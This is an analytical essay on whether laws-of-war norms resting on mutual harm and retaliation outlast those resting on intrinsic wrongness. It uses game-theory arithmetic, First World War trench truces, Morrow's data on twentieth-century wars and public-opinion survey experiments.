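# Do Norms Justified by Mutual Harm Outlast Norms Justified by Intrinsic Wrongness?

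## Two reasons for restraint, and what it means for a norm to last

The laws of war, most of which lawyers now call international humanitarian law, limit what armies may do to enemy soldiers and civilians. Some protect people, such as prisoners, the wounded and medical staff. Others restrict weapons, such as poison gas, expanding bullets and landmines. No world government enforces these rules, so they hold only where states and soldiers have reasons to keep them. People have long offered two kinds of reasons. An army may spare prisoners so that the enemy will spare the soldiers it captures. It may also refuse to torture prisoners because torture is wrong, however the enemy treats its own captives.

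While both sides comply, an observer cannot tell which reason is at work, but the difference appears when the enemy starts killing its prisoners. An army that spared captives only to protect its own soldiers loses much of its reason to keep sparing them. An army that refuses to torture because it considers torture wrong has the same reason as before, though it may find refusing harder. This suggests that rules resting on intrinsic wrongness should last longer. But it is equally plausible that in a war for survival, fear of retaliation is a stronger motive than conscience. The history of the laws of war offers some evidence. The question matters now because governments are arguing over limits on AI weapons and advanced AI, and those limits have hardly any history of their own.

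### The terms

A norm is a shared standard of conduct that parties expect one another to follow, whether or not it is written into law. The sociologist Peter Blau used the word more narrowly, for moral codes that override self-interest, and so would not connect reciprocity with norms. The political scientist Robert Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in International Relations*, preferred a definition wide enough to include standards "to some of which even egoists could conform". The wide definition is better for this subject because the narrow one would exclude by definition any norm sustained by self-interest.

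A reciprocity norm is one that its supporters defend and keep because they expect the other side to answer a violation in kind. An abhorrence norm is one that its supporters defend because they consider the act wrong in itself, whatever the other side does. Both labels describe justifications, and one rule can have both. For example, many people who think torture is wrong in itself also hope that their own side's restraint will protect its captured soldiers.

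Defection, a term from game theory, means breaking a norm that the other side is keeping. An army defects if it shoots its prisoners while the enemy still feeds and houses the prisoners it holds. If the enemy then shoots some prisoners to force a stop, that is a reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act done to make an enemy stop its own violations. A reprisal differs from revenge in its purpose, but its victims are often people who had no part in the original wrong. This is one place where the two kinds of norm conflict. Keohane gives the example of Shiite militants hijacking an American airliner in June 1985. He notes that many ethical doctrines would have condemned the United States for seizing innocent Shiite hostages in return, even if the seizure could have been expected to produce an agreement. If only one side finds an act abhorrent, that side may be unable to retaliate in kind when it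 needs to.

Unnecessary suffering is the legal test for injury to combatants beyond what is needed to disable them. The test is comparative, although its name suggests pure abhorrence, because whether a wound is excessive depends on what the attacker needed to achieve. Reisman's *Holding the Center of the Law of Armed Conflict* divides the law of war into principles that a commander applies case by case, weighing force against military necessity, and a set of absolute prohibitions. "Absolute" here means that no commander may plead necessity. It does not mean that the prohibition still binds after the enemy has broken it. A treaty can forbid a weapon in every battle, however desperate, yet release a party once the enemy uses it.

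### Retaliation, shared danger and the expected return

"Mutual harm" covers two things that people often confuse. One is retaliation, the harm an enemy chooses to inflict in response to a violation. The other is shared danger, the harm a violation does to everyone, including the violator, even if no one retaliates. Shooting prisoners exposes an army only to retaliation, since the act itself does the shooters no physical harm. Spreading plague among enemy troops endangers the attacker even if the enemy never learns who did it, because the disease may spread to the attacker's own troops.

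In *War and Massacre*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1972) gives an example from domestic politics that involves both kinds of harm. A candidate for office considers blackmailing an opponent or stuffing the ballot boxes. Nagel observes that some such tricks may backfire, and that all candidates also have an interest in an unspoken agreement to keep certain personal matters out of campaigns. That agreement works only if the opponent could break it too, whereas a trick can backfire without the opponent doing anything.

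Fear of retaliation works only if the enemy can notice the violation, work out who committed it and still hit back, and an enemy close to defeat may be unable to do any of these. Shared danger requires no such enemy, and it persists after the other side defects, because if one army has already released a plague, a second release normally makes things worse for both. But a vaccine that protected only the attacker's troops would make plague much more like an ordinary weapon. Shared danger also restrains only a government that believes in the danger and expects to bear a good part of it.

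The harm of a bad precedent falls between the two reasons. Nagel mentions it when he grants that an exceptional measure with good results in one conflict may have disastrous effects in the long run. The harm comes through other people's choices, perhaps years later in another war, and those people need not be retaliating against anyone. To classify such cases, it helps to ask from whom a party expects a benefit in return for its restraint, and when.

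Most later writers use Keohane's distinction between specific and diffuse reciprocity. Specific reciprocity is an exchange of items of equivalent value between specified partners. In diffuse reciprocity, the parties measure equivalence less strictly, and each may treat its partners as a group. A state that practises it expects a return over time from someone in the group, and its cooperation depends more on the group continuing to function than on any one member's conduct. Bryan Peeler (2026), in the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation*, applies both ideas to war. The regular prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine are specific reciprocity. A state practises diffuse reciprocity when it treats detainees well to build its reputation and uphold a system from which it benefits.

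Diffuse reciprocity makes it harder to predict which norms will last. A state may keep sparing prisoners even when its present enemy kills them, because it is concerned about how its allies and future enemies will respond. Its conduct then looks principled even though its motive is self-interested.

Reciprocity can also be defined too broadly. Peeler counts it as diffuse reciprocity when a commander tells troops to treat prisoners humanely because "that's what makes us different". He also describes a reciprocal recognition of the enemy as a moral subject that need not collapse when the enemy behaves badly. If reciprocity includes restraint that expects nothing back from anyone, no evidence could distinguish it from abhorrence. A stricter definition, which leaves the question open to evidence, is that a norm is a reciprocity norm only to the extent that its supporters would drop it if they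 stopped expecting a return. Real arguments often mix the two. Peeler recounts that after the attacks of September 2001, the American senator and former prisoner of war John McCain argued for keeping the Geneva rules against enemies who ignored them, both to preserve America's own claims to decent treatment and to maintain moral legitimacy.

### Mavrodes and Nagel on the enemy who defects

Philosophers had argued over the same divide in the 1970s. In *Conventions and the Morality of War* (1975), George Mavrodes examined the rule against deliberately killing noncombatants. The traditional defence of the rule is that noncombatants are innocent. Mavrodes doubted that this marks a moral difference, and Jollimore (2007), in *Terrorism, War, and The Killing of the Innocent*, quotes his main example, a barely educated conscript who does not understand the war, has no heart for it, and carries ammunition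 or strings telephone wire. Under the rule, he is still a legitimate target. Mavrodes concluded that the protection of noncombatants comes from a convention, a mutually kept practice that replaces all-out war with "a certain form of limited combat". He compared it to a traffic convention. Driving on the left is not wrong in itself, but it is very wrong in a country where everyone else drives on the right. The convention's expected results, chiefly fewer deaths, justify it.

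The duty therefore depends on the convention being in operation. Suppose a country's cause is just, killing noncombatants would advance it, and no convention exists. If the country holds back alone, Mavrodes argued in a passage that Jollimore reproduces, it seems to choose "the greater of two evils", and it is hard to see how morality could oblige it to do so. Considerations of justice and proportionality still apply, so the argument does not permit massacre at will. It also concerns a world without the convention, which is not quite the same as a world in which the enemy has just broken it. A convention can survive a violation, as the rule of the road survives one driver on the wrong side. Mavrodes's reasoning makes it urgent to know how many violations would end a convention, but it does not settle that question.

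Jollimore thinks the whole approach is mistaken. He objects that if only results matter, a convention that allowed the killing of children on Tuesdays and Thursdays would be preferable whenever it reduced the total harm done by war. He also imagines that the September 2001 attackers had been utilitarians with good reason to expect their attack to save more lives than it took. Mavrodes, he argues, would then have to grant that they had a good moral reason to act, while most people would find it easier to believe that nothing could have justified the attack. These are strong objections to treating convention as the whole moral basis of the rule, but they do not show that conventions are weak in practice. Jeremy Waldron (2009), in *Civilians, Terrorism, and Deadly Serious Conventions*, also asks what moral character such rules have, and calls them "deadly serious conventions" in his title. Finlay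 (2018), in *The Deadly Serious Causes of Legitimate Rebellion*, replies that the causes people fight for may also be deadly serious, sometimes enough to oblige them to break the law.

In Nagel's account, utilitarianism gives priority to what will happen, and absolutism to what one is doing. An absolutist may care a great deal about consequences but does not let them justify murder or torture. Nagel explains this restriction by arguing that hostility is a relation between persons and must be aimed at whatever it is about the enemy that makes him a threat. A soldier with a bayonet can tell his opponent that it is one or the other of them. A torturer pulling out a prisoner's fingernails to get names has no such justification to give him, because the usefulness of the names could justify the torture only to the world at large.

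On this view, the enemy's violation of the norm changes very little. Nagel gives the example of a quarrel over a taxi fare. Flattening the driver's tyre or mocking his accent is inappropriate, and "it remains inappropriate" even if the driver insults the passenger's race or empties his suitcase into the street. Likewise, a prisoner does not become a legitimate target for torture when his government begins torturing others.

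Nagel calls his defence of absolutism "somewhat qualified", which matters for any claim about how long such norms last. He accepts that circumstances may be so extreme that a person has no choice but to do something terrible, and that the case for atrocities can be powerful when a weaker party faces annihilation or enslavement. Even then, he insists, the violation "does not become all right". If a desperate government broke a rule after the convention behind it had collapsed, Mavrodes could hold that the government had broken no duty. Nagel would still hold that it had done wrong, possibly with no right course open to it.

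*War and Massacre* also implies that a norm will hold better if it forbids officials to weigh the benefits of a monstrous measure than if it encourages them to. Nagel argues that once officials treat such a measure as a serious option, talk of freedom, peace and prosperity will ease their consciences, and calculations of national interest will not stop them. This is a hypothesis about how people behave, and his own examples count against it as often as they support it. For instance, he thought napalm an atrocity in all circumstances he could imagine, yet the United States was dropping it as he wrote.

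### The stated reason, the written condition and the working motive

Part of the difficulty is that the reason people give for a rule in public can differ from the conditions lawyers write into it, and both can differ from what makes soldiers and states comply. Nagel himself allows that the parties' mutual interests explain some restrictions on weapons and on the treatment of prisoners, although public argument on these subjects tends to rely most on moral reasons.

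*Reciprocity and the Law of War*, a study of how the law developed, distinguishes two forms of reciprocity that can be written into a treaty. The obligational form confines the law to conflicts between parties with parallel legal commitments, while the observational form allows a party to suspend or end its observance after a breach. A treaty may contain either, both or neither. According to the study, late twentieth-century agreements weakened this reciprocity but did not remove it.

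The unconditional wording of a rule is weak evidence of why states follow it. States have promised since 1929 to respect the Geneva rules on prisoners "in all circumstances", yet Peeler argues in *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* that the United States gave Viet Cong detainees prisoner-of-war status out of concern for Americans in enemy hands. Conversely, officers who would never shoot a captive can defend their restraint to sceptical superiors as good policy. Some motives fit neither justification. An army may treat prisoners decently because enemy soldiers surrender more readily when they hear of it, which benefits the army whether or not the enemy does the same.

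For this reason, a norm's official justification is weak evidence of what sustains it. Better evidence comes from cases where one source of support disappears while the others remain.

### Three tests of lasting

Three kinds of event do this, and a norm lasts to the extent that restraint comes through them.

- **An enemy's defection.** The other side breaks the rule, and the test is whether the wronged side goes on keeping it. Specific reciprocity gives it little reason to, except as a way of coaxing the enemy back. Diffuse reciprocity gives it some reason, and abhorrence gives it as much as before.
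- **Technological change.** A new device may make the forbidden act more useful, remove a shared danger, or do much the same harm by a route that the wording of the rule does not cover. None of the justifications makes an obvious prediction here. Much depends on whether people attach the wrong to a particular object or to what it does to a body.
- **A rising threat.** A state that gave something up in safe years comes to fear attack or defeat, and the price of restraint goes up. Retaliation may still deter it if the enemy can hit back. Abhorrence has to stand against the kind of pressure under which Nagel thought an absolutist position might become untenable.

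In each case we should look at conduct, because a treaty can remain in force long after armies have stopped obeying it. Nagel saw this in the rule protecting medical personnel and the wounded, which he described as universally recognised yet apparently "turning into a dead letter in Vietnam". Soldiers may also observe a limit that no treaty imposes. A single violation does not settle whether a norm has lasted, but it is stronger evidence against the norm when the government responsible changes its orders to allow the act than when it punishes the offenders.

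A state may keep a rule for decades because it has no use for what the rule forbids. The military value of a weapon or practice is what a force gives up by forgoing it, given the substitutes it has. Where that value is close to nothing, long compliance is poor evidence that the state feared retaliation or believed the weapon or practice was wrong. The informative cases are those in which somebody wanted to break the rule and had the means to do it.

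## How the threat of retaliation keeps a norm in force

A government that wants to break a rule and is able to may still keep it if it expects the enemy's retaliation to hurt it more than the violation would help it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to work out when this will happen. The usual model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which can be illustrated with a few invented numbers.

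### The arithmetic

Suppose two armies fight repeated rounds, and in each round each army either keeps a rule or breaks it. Each gets 3 points if both keep it and 1 point if both break it. If only one army breaks it, that army gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, an army scores more by breaking the rule whatever the enemy does, so two self-interested armies end up with 1 point each, although both would prefer 3.

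Now suppose that after every round there is a chance p of another. Each army keeps the rule until the other breaks it, and then breaks it for the rest of the war. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − p), so an army that keeps the rule can expect 3/(1 − p) in total. An army that defects gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + p/(1 − p). Restraint pays at least as well when

3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p)

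which simplifies to p ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If the chance of another round is lower than that, the war is too likely to end before retaliation has cost the violator anything much.

If a new technology raises the payoff from violating alone from 5 to 9, the chance of another round must be at least (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75 to sustain restraint. A norm that held in a war with a 60% chance of another round would then fail, even though nobody had changed their mind about it. If the victim cannot retaliate, or finds the act too repugnant to copy, then even at the original payoffs the violator gets 5 in every round instead of 3, and restraint is the worse choice whatever the value of p.

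Armies also make mistakes. Suppose each side breaks the rule by accident in 5% of rounds, because a shell goes astray or a soldier disobeys orders. The chance that neither side has an accident in a given round is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, so the first accident comes after about ten rounds on average. If retaliation is permanent, the norm ends there, even though neither army wanted to end it.

Forgiving strategies limit the damage by limiting the punishment. An army might answer a violation with a fixed number of rounds of its own violations and then return to restraint. With the original payoffs, a defector gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each round of mutual violation that follows. One round of punishment cancels the gain only if that round is certain to come. Two rounds are enough if p is at least about 0.62. This is higher than the 0.5 needed for permanent retaliation, but the norm can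 now survive accidents. If violating alone yields 9, the punishment has to last at least four rounds, and four rounds are enough only if p is at least about 0.89. A more tempting weapon therefore leaves less room for forgiveness, and each accident does more damage because the punishment lasts longer.

### Truces in the trenches

During the First World War, soldiers on the Western Front practised this kind of restraint against their generals' wishes. Between major battles, many units fired to miss or did not fire at all. One British staff officer was astonished to see Germans walking about within rifle range while his own side took no notice. The troops called this "live and let live". The political scientist Robert Axelrod describes it in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, first published in 1984, relying on the sociologist Tony Ashworth's study of diaries and letters from nearly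 every British division.

Axelrod treats the opposing battalions, each of about a thousand men, as players in a repeated game. In most battles units meet and move on, but in the trenches of the First World War the same units faced each other for long periods, so they were very likely to meet again. Restraint often began by chance, when both sides ate at the same hour or heavy rain stopped the fighting. Officers soon suppressed open truces with courts-martial, but unspoken ones were harder to stop. Battalions changed places with their reserves about every eight days, but the men leaving explained the local understandings to the men arriving.

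Soldiers understood that the threat of retaliation held the arrangement together. One wrote in 1915 that it would be child's play to shell the crowded road behind the German trenches, but that the Germans would then cut off British rations too. German snipers showed their skill by shooting holes in cottage walls. When one side went too far, the other often fired back two or three shots for each one, and a British officer explained that his men seldom used rifle grenades because the Germans returned three for every one. These exchanges usually died down, partly because many shots missed and partly because the side that had started the exchange tended not to continue it. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, points out that this fits badly with the popular reading of the truces as tit for tat, a strategy of copying whatever the enemy did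 last. Under strict tit for tat, a single accident would make the two armies retaliate against each other indefinitely. The soldiers' practice of hitting back hard and then stopping looks more like the forgiving strategies above.

The truces were weakest where soldiers had less to fear from retaliation. Artillery crews were much less exposed to return fire than the infantry and had less reason to hold back, so the infantry courted the artillery's forward observers, sometimes with gifts of food. The high commands had no stake in the truces. Allied generals believed that Germany would run out of men first, so they counted equal losses as a gain. But they could not easily tell who was shooting to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it was asked to prove that it had patrolled.

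In Axelrod's account, the system ended because of raids, in which ten to two hundred men were ordered to kill or capture enemy soldiers in their trenches. The men could not fake a raid, because headquarters could count the prisoners or the casualties. Headquarters also ordered the retaliatory raids, so the men could no longer let a quarrel die down. The British command had begun raiding partly to show its French allies that it was doing its share, and it did not fully realize that it was destroying the truces.

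By then the soldiers' motives had changed. After a German salvo interrupted a quiet spell, a Saxon soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise. He said he hoped no one was hurt and blamed the Prussian artillery. Axelrod reads this as moral regret, not just a wish to avoid retaliation. Once the raids began, soldiers felt just as morally bound to avenge dead comrades. They had come to see restraint as partly a moral matter, but it still ended when the bargain behind it broke down.

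The statistician Andrew Gelman (2008), in *Methodology as ideology*, argues that the soldiers were not in a prisoner's dilemma, because holding fire immediately reduced their own risk. In a later post on the political science site Good Authority, he adds that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get men to shoot, and credits Joanne Gowa with making the same point in 1986. Axelrod's case assumes that killing enemies today would help a unit survive a major battle later. If Gelman is right, the truces are weaker evidence that retaliation can restrain someone who would otherwise gain by attacking. The philosophers Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, also think Axelrod's success is greatly overstated, and argue that a narrative of the situation explains what a table of payoffs alone cannot. Both are fair criticisms of the model, but the remarks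 about rations and grenades show that soldiers expected retaliation in kind and acted on that expectation.

### Treaties as shared expectations

Battalions a few hundred yards apart could work out terms by trial and error, but governments going to war have less opportunity to do this and may disagree about which acts are forbidden. The political scientist James Morrow argues that treaties help solve this problem. He set out the theory in draft chapters for a New York University law seminar, IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), and published the finished book, *Order within Anarchy*, in 2014.

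Morrow starts from the game theorist's idea of an equilibrium, a pattern of conduct in which nobody gains by changing course alone. Each side must also expect the other to follow the pattern. Several patterns are usually possible, so much depends on which one the parties expect. Morrow compares the unwritten codes of North American and international ice hockey. Fights are common in the North American game, but players have signals for starting them and stop when one man goes down. In international hockey, fights are rare but unrestrained, and in 1987 officials had to turn off the arena lights to end a brawl between the Canadian and Soviet junior teams.

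In this theory, a treaty records the expectation of restraint, and a state that ratifies it publicly signals that it accepts that expectation. Ratification also helps to screen out states that intend to break the rule, since a government that wants to fight without restraint has no reason to lead others to expect it. For the treaty to work, each side must be able to learn from it what the other will treat as a violation and what is likely to follow, but neither side has to become more humane.

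Morrow thinks such expectations have to hold in three places at once, the most familiar being between states. In his model, a government weighs the added harm from violations against the added chance of winning the next battle. An agreement is hardest to sustain when one side is about to win, because one more victory may then end the war, and with it the risk of retaliation. The law professor Eric Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, adds that a state may also break a rule that puts its enemy at a disadvantage, because it cannot expect the enemy to comply.

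The second place is the battlefield, where a soldier has to decide whether an enemy with his hands up is really surrendering. *Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009) models these encounters as a game in which soldiers from two armies meet in random pairs and each honours or breaks the rule. Each gets 0 if both honour it and −1 if both break it. A soldier who breaks the rule alone gets a temptation T minus a personal loss, which is spread evenly across the army from 0 to 1. His victim gets V, a negative number that measures how exposed the victim was.

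When T is 0.1 and V is −1.4, only a tenth of the soldiers would break the rule against an enemy certain to honour it. Yet the model has three self-fulfilling outcomes, in which 20%, 50% or all of the soldiers on each side break it. Soldiers mostly hold back if they expect few violations, but shoot first to protect themselves if they expect many. If V worsens only slightly, to −1.5, universal violation is the only outcome left. The soldiers in this game aren't punishing past violations, since the same two never expect to meet again. Apparent retaliation may therefore be self-protection, and armies may start doing it without any change of policy.

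The remaining problem is discipline within each army. Commanders who want to comply must train, watch and punish their own troops. Monitoring costs money and jailing soldiers takes them away from the front, so in Morrow's model a state that finds detection too expensive ignores the violations. The enemy sees only the violations and has to guess whether they are policy or indiscipline. If it retaliates too strongly, it may start a spiral, but if it does nothing, the other side has little reason to control its troops. Morrow calls this uncertainty noise. It corresponds to the rate of accidental violations in the repeated game, except that better discipline can lower it.

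### What the wars of the twentieth century show

To test the theory, Morrow and his colleague Hyeran Jo compiled data on the interstate wars from the Boxer Rebellion, which began in 1899, to the Gulf War of 1991. They divided each war into pairs of states that fought each other and coded each state's conduct towards the other separately in nine areas: aerial bombing, armistices, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners, the wounded, and declarations of war.

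The coders scored how serious and how frequent a state's violations were, each from 1 to 4, and Morrow grouped the combinations into full, high, low and no compliance. They also recorded whether violations were state policy, how clearly illegal they were, and how good the evidence was. There were 947 observations, excluding declarations of war, which happen only once, and most cases where the coders had to fall back on standard assumptions. Compliance was full in 41% of the observations, high in 32% and low in 21%. In the other 6%, the state in effect ignored the rule.

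Compliance differed more by issue area than by anything else Morrow measured. The table lists the issue areas in the order he ranked them after statistical adjustment, but the scores shown are unadjusted. Each score adds the two sides' levels, so 2 means both complied fully and 8 means neither complied at all.

| Issue area, best record first | Average combined score | Who can usually commit a violation |
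|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 2.49 | Troops whose command has issued the weapons |
| Armistices and ceasefires | 3.29 | Local commanders |
| Conduct at sea | 3.56 | Ship captains |
| Aerial bombing | 3.39 | Pilots |
| Cultural property | 4.18 | Individual soldiers |
| The wounded | 4.24 | Individual soldiers |
| Prisoners of war | 4.64 | Individual soldiers |
| Civilians | 5.09 | Individual soldiers |

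The order fits the theory of noise. Rules hold best where a few commanders control the means of breaking them and worst where every armed man can break them on his own. But the issue areas also differ in other ways. Many people find gas especially repugnant, and its military value is open to dispute, so central control may not be the only reason gas ranks first.

The effect of ratification is harder to see. States complied fully in 42% of observations when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, and in 39% otherwise. Morrow finds a clearer pattern only after adjusting for issue area, relative power, type of government and other factors, when joint ratification goes with somewhat more restraint and a much closer match between one side's violations and the other's. He estimates that states' responses to violations were from about 1.25 to more than 2.5 times as strong under joint ratification,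 depending on the comparison. This is what one would expect if treaties work through reciprocity, because the commitment that encourages restraint also permits states to respond to violations.

Democracies behaved better when they had ratified a treaty, even if the enemy had not. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record, partly because no treaty on aerial bombing came into force. For other governments, ratifying alone made little difference, as *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) also reports. Morrow (2014), in *Conclusion*, writes that only the threat of retaliation can restrain autocracies, which often do not fear it. A survey experiment by the law professor Adam Chilton, in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, gives qualified support to the idea that democracies may comply when they expect reciprocity.

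In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, Chilton doubts how far the findings reach. He observes that 196 countries have joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949. If nearly every state has ratified, and most did so long ago, ratification is weak evidence of what a government intends now. Pressing reluctant states to join weakens the signal further. Chilton also notes that Morrow left out civil wars, which have become more common than wars between states. Rebels cannot ratify the Geneva Conventions as states do, so the theory is least useful for civil wars, which account for much of today's fighting.

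The evidence for retaliation looks strong at first. The two sides complied at the same level in more than half of the pairs, and were no more than one level apart in over 90%. Morrow estimates that once one side had broken a rule, the chance that the other would break it within five days was almost five in six, compared with about a 15% chance of a first violation in the whole opening month of a war. States also generally retaliated in kind; he found no regular pattern of, for example, attacking civilians because the enemy had abused prisoners.

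That last finding reveals a gap in deterrence, because a victim without the same weapon may be unable to retaliate effectively. Morrow looked at 17 cases in which a state began serious violations unexpectedly early in a war. He judged that in at least 11 of them, the violator stood to gain even if the victim retaliated. Ethiopia, for instance, had too few aircraft to answer Italian bombing in 1935.

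The timing of violations is relevant to the test of rising threat. First violations cluster in the opening weeks, and the daily risk falls to less than half its initial level within a month. Morrow expected the winning side to commit most late first violations, while others have pointed to losers desperate to avoid defeat. He found only nine serious cases after the first year of fighting, and neither explanation fits them. In five, neither side was clearly ahead. Iraq's use of gas against Iran comes closest to an act of desperation, but Iraq was losing ground near the border and was not close to defeat.

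This evidence does not prove that fear of retaliation restrained the armies that complied. Morrow concedes that where both sides complied, his data cannot separate deterrence from self-restraint. The data also cannot show which side was responding to the other during a war, because each score covers the whole war. Brutal fighting may have led both sides to commit violations, or soldiers may have committed them to protect themselves, as in the battlefield model.

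Morrow lists 16 cases in which one side complied while the other committed frequent major violations. In most of them, the complying side could do little to retaliate, as when the United States bombed North Korea. He counts at most seven in which the complying side seems to have chosen restraint, and five of those concern the treatment of enemy wounded.

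## How moral revulsion keeps a norm in force

Morrow found only a few cases in which an army chose restraint although it could have hit back. Fear of retaliation cannot explain these cases, which suggest that some governments and soldiers hold back because they find the act repugnant. Repugnance restrains an army only if it changes what people propose, order or carry out. It can do this in several ways, some of which work even on a violator who has no scruples.

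### From revulsion to restraint

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what he called sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars to save a child or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. They condemned the administrator who kept the money. When the administrator instead had to choose between two children, they approved of long deliberation. But when the choice was between a child and money, they thought less of an administrator who saved the child after long deliberation than of one who did so at once, so a person can lose standing just by considering trading a sacred value for money.

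If an officer expects that proposing to poison the enemy's wells would end his career, he will probably not propose it, and his government will then never compare the advantages and disadvantages. Nagel argued similarly that a rule holds better if officials are not allowed to weigh monstrous measures at all.

Revulsion also restrains governments that want to count as civilised. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) recall in *Too brutal for war* that in 1139 the Second Lateran Council, an assembly of the Catholic Church, forbade the use of the crossbow against Christians as "hateful to God". The diplomats who banned small exploding projectiles at Saint Petersburg in 1868 spoke of war between civilised nations. A government that sees itself as civilised damages that self-image if it uses a weapon it associates with outlaws. Allison and colleagues also discuss a 2023 study in which Smetana and colleagues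 found Americans more averse to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones, possibly because they connect gas with "rogue" states. The wish to be civilised is a stronger restraint when it comes from self-respect than from concern for reputation, because a government that cares only about its reputation can still break the rule in secret.

Over time, armies build a ban into their routines by no longer buying the weapon or training troops to use it. States that have joined the 1977 protocol on international armed conflicts must also determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. A general who decides during a war that he wants the banned weapon may then have no shells, no trained crews and a legal opinion against using it. The United States, for example, has no active chemical or biological weapons programme and no stockpile, although Allison and colleagues note that it could rebuild one. Such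 arrangements can outlast the revulsion that produced them. But armies make the same arrangements for rules that began as bargains, so a legal review is not in itself evidence of revulsion.

Outsiders can penalize violators who feel no revulsion themselves. Rebels may be especially sensitive to such penalties because they often need foreign approval. Lupu and Wallace (2024) point out in *The Laws of War and Public Support for Foreign Combatants* that American recognition gave Libya's rebels access to billions of dollars in frozen funds.

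To find out whether foreign publics care about compliance, Lupu and Wallace surveyed 2,009 Americans, 2,198 Britons and 2,051 French people in 2019. Participants read about an unnamed civil war in which each side was either "following" or "violating" international laws on how to fight. Only that word changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval of a government that followed the law was higher in all three countries:

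| Country | Approval if the government violated the law | Approval if it followed the law |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| United Kingdom | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| France | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The results for rebels were similar. Participants were also more willing to help a side that complied, but few wanted to send troops. In Britain, support for military intervention on the government's behalf rose from about 12% to 16%. In a follow-up survey of 549 Americans in 2024, compliance made a bigger difference to approval when important American interests were at stake in the scenario.

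Lupu and Wallace found no evidence that approval of one side's compliance depended on how the other side behaved. This is what one would expect of an abhorrence norm. Their analysis also suggests that participants approved of compliance partly because they thought it was morally right. However, the participants were judging foreigners in a war that did not involve them, and restraint by either side would have required no sacrifice from them.

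### Adding a moral cost to the game

The repeated game can represent all these pressures with one number. Let m be the cost, in points, that an army bears in every round in which it breaks the rule, whether through guilt, disgrace or the loss of foreign support. If the enemy retaliates permanently, an army that defects now gets 5 − m in the first round and 1 − m in every later one. Restraint pays at least as well when

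3/(1 − p) ≥ (5 − m) + p(1 − m)/(1 − p)

which simplifies to p ≥ (5 − 3 − m)/(5 − 1).

With no moral cost, the chance of another round must be at least 0.5 for restraint to hold, as before. If the moral cost m is 1, a chance of 0.25 is enough. If m is 2 or more, the army needs no threat of retaliation, because violating the rule while the enemy keeps it brings no more than the 3 points from mutual restraint. The army would keep the rule even on the last day of the war, against an enemy that could not hit back.

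If a more useful weapon raises the payoff from violating alone to 9, the threshold becomes (9 − 3 − m)/(9 − 1), and the moral penalty m must reach 6 before moral revulsion alone restrains the army. An army with m = 2, which previously needed no deterrent, now complies only if there is at least a 50% chance of another round and the enemy is willing to retaliate.

Moral revulsion also makes an army less willing to retaliate. If the enemy breaks the rule in every round, an army that endures it gets 0, and an army that answers in kind gets 1 − m, where m is the strength of its revulsion. Once m exceeds 1, enduring the violations is the better choice. An enemy who knows this and has no scruples then has no reason to follow the rule.

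| Moral cost m | Chance of another round needed if violating alone pays 5 | The same if it pays 9 | Payoff from answering in kind (enduring pays 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0 |
| 2 | none needed | 0.5, if the enemy would retaliate | −1 |
| 6 | none needed | none needed | −5 |

The danger is greatest at intermediate levels of revulsion. An army with a moral cost (m) of 1.5 is too squeamish to retaliate, but it would still gain by breaking the rule first, because violating alone would leave it with 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. If both armies are like this, each does best by violating while the other tolerates it. With the original payoffs, this happens only when m is between 1 and 2. When violating alone pays 9, it happens when m is between 1 and 6. Within that range, revulsion can leave a norm weaker than no revulsion would, because it removes the threat of retaliation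 but leaves much of the temptation to violate first.

A government can avoid the problem if it has another way to punish the violator. A state that refuses to torture can still cut off trade or put the torturers on trial after the war. Morrow's finding that states generally retaliate in kind suggests that such substitutes are less common or less effective than they should be. In the model, m also stays the same throughout the war, but people who would never have started abusing prisoners may feel differently once the enemy has abused prisoners from their own side.

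### Whether opposition depends on the enemy

In the working paper *Individuals or Issues?*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) surveyed 1,851 Americans and 1,850 Germans in February 2018. Each participant read about countries that had agreed five years earlier to cooperate on an issue such as trade, torture, or biological and chemical weapons. In some versions, one country had since broken the agreement. Participants said whether their own government should end the cooperation and whether it should copy the violation.

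People were significantly more willing to match the other country's conduct on trade and foreign investment than on any other issue. The odds of matching rather than not matching were about 1.6 times as high for trade as for torture. In terms of the game, most people seem to attach a small moral penalty to a tariff and a large one to torture. But views on torture and weapons depended much more on a person's general belief in reciprocity than views on trade did, so at least some people's opposition to torture is conditional.

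The evidence for conditional opposition is stronger on the treatment of prisoners of war. In the survey experiments Chu (2019) reports in *A Clash of Norms?*, Americans' support for humane treatment depended on the enemy's behaviour, especially among people who believed that the United States was legally committed to treating prisoners humanely. This is consistent with people understanding the Geneva rules as a contract they may break once the enemy has, rather than as a reason to oppose abuse whatever the enemy does. Chu had already concluded in his dissertation, *Essays on liberal norms, public opinion, and the law of war* (2018), that knowing the law can make people more willing to endorse violations in response to the enemy's.

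Earlier studies had found no such effect. Chu blames their control groups, whose members were told nothing about the enemy and had to make their own assumptions. If many of them assumed that the enemy was already abusing prisoners, they would have answered much like people who were told so, and the effect would not have shown up. Chilton's survey experiment and Morrow's findings on joint ratification point in the same direction as Chu's.

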